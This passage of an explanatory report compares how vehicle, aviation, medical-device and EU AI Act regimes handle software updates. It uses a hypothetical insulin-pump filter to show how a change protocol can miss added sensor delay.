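A written rule can stay the same while the system's behaviour changes. Waymo's August 2025 release, which led to the school bus recall, changed how the software predicted other road users. Similarly, suppose an insulin pump's rule is to suspend insulin below 80 mg/dL, and an update smooths the sensor readings, which delays them by five minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, the pump now suspends insulin when the true level is 70, but an auditor who compared the old and new rules would find no difference.

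The regimes deal with such an update in very different ways:

| Regime | What has to happen before release |
|---|---|
| UN and EU vehicle approval | The manufacturer assesses the effect and reports changes that bear on the approval. The authority decides whether to test again |
| Britain (planned) | The manufacturer follows the update conditions in its authorisation |
| US vehicles | The manufacturer decides alone |
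| Aviation | Engineers trace what the change affects, then repeat the relevant reviews and tests |
| US clinical decision support, if exempt | The developer makes sure that the software still meets the four criteria |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer applies again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider needs a new assessment for a substantial modification, but not for changes that the first assessment already covered |

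Under several of these regimes, the manufacturer first judges what the update affects. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to have a process for making that judgement and to track the software versions relevant to approval. In September 2026 the UN working party adopted amendments to the regulation's provisions on both. Such a process can still fail if an engineer concludes that the update doesn't affect school buses because the school bus rule hasn't changed.

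Aviation's method is better at catching this mistake because the trace links a rule to everything that supplies its inputs. For a conventional filter, an engineer could follow the trace from the smoothed reading to the suspension rule and repeat the test at 80 mg/dL. With a learned filter, the trace would still lead to the right test, but the engineer would have to measure the delay because reading the new weights would not reveal it.

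Consumer Reports similarly argues that a car's safety case, if written only once, goes out of date as the software evolves, so manufacturers need a process that keeps its claims valid. A written rule can help with this even if it has no part in controlling the car. In the replay test suggested earlier for stopped school buses, the rule is useful because it stays the same between releases, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the software.

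The FDA has the most developed method for learned devices, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. The plan has three parts. For the glucose filter, they might look like this:

1. **The changes.** The manufacturer may retrain the filter on data from new sensors, but may not alter the dosing rules.
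2. **The protocol.** Each new filter has to run on stored readings from patients whose data played no part in the training. It passes only if it delays the readings by no more than two minutes and misses no more lows than the current filter.
3. **The impact assessment.** The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and how the protocol controls the risks.

With glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a two-minute delay means the pump suspends insulin at 76 mg/dL rather than 70. A filter that fails the protocol can't be released under the plan. The AI Act's exception for changes covered by the first assessment works on the same principle.

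Whether an update passes then depends on what the protocol measures. Heavier smoothing lengthens a filter's delay but removes more noise, so a slower filter can have a smaller average error while glucose is steady, which is most of the time. If the protocol tested only average error, the slower filter could pass as an improvement. The regulator has to notice the missing limit on delay when it reviews the plan, because it will not review the update.
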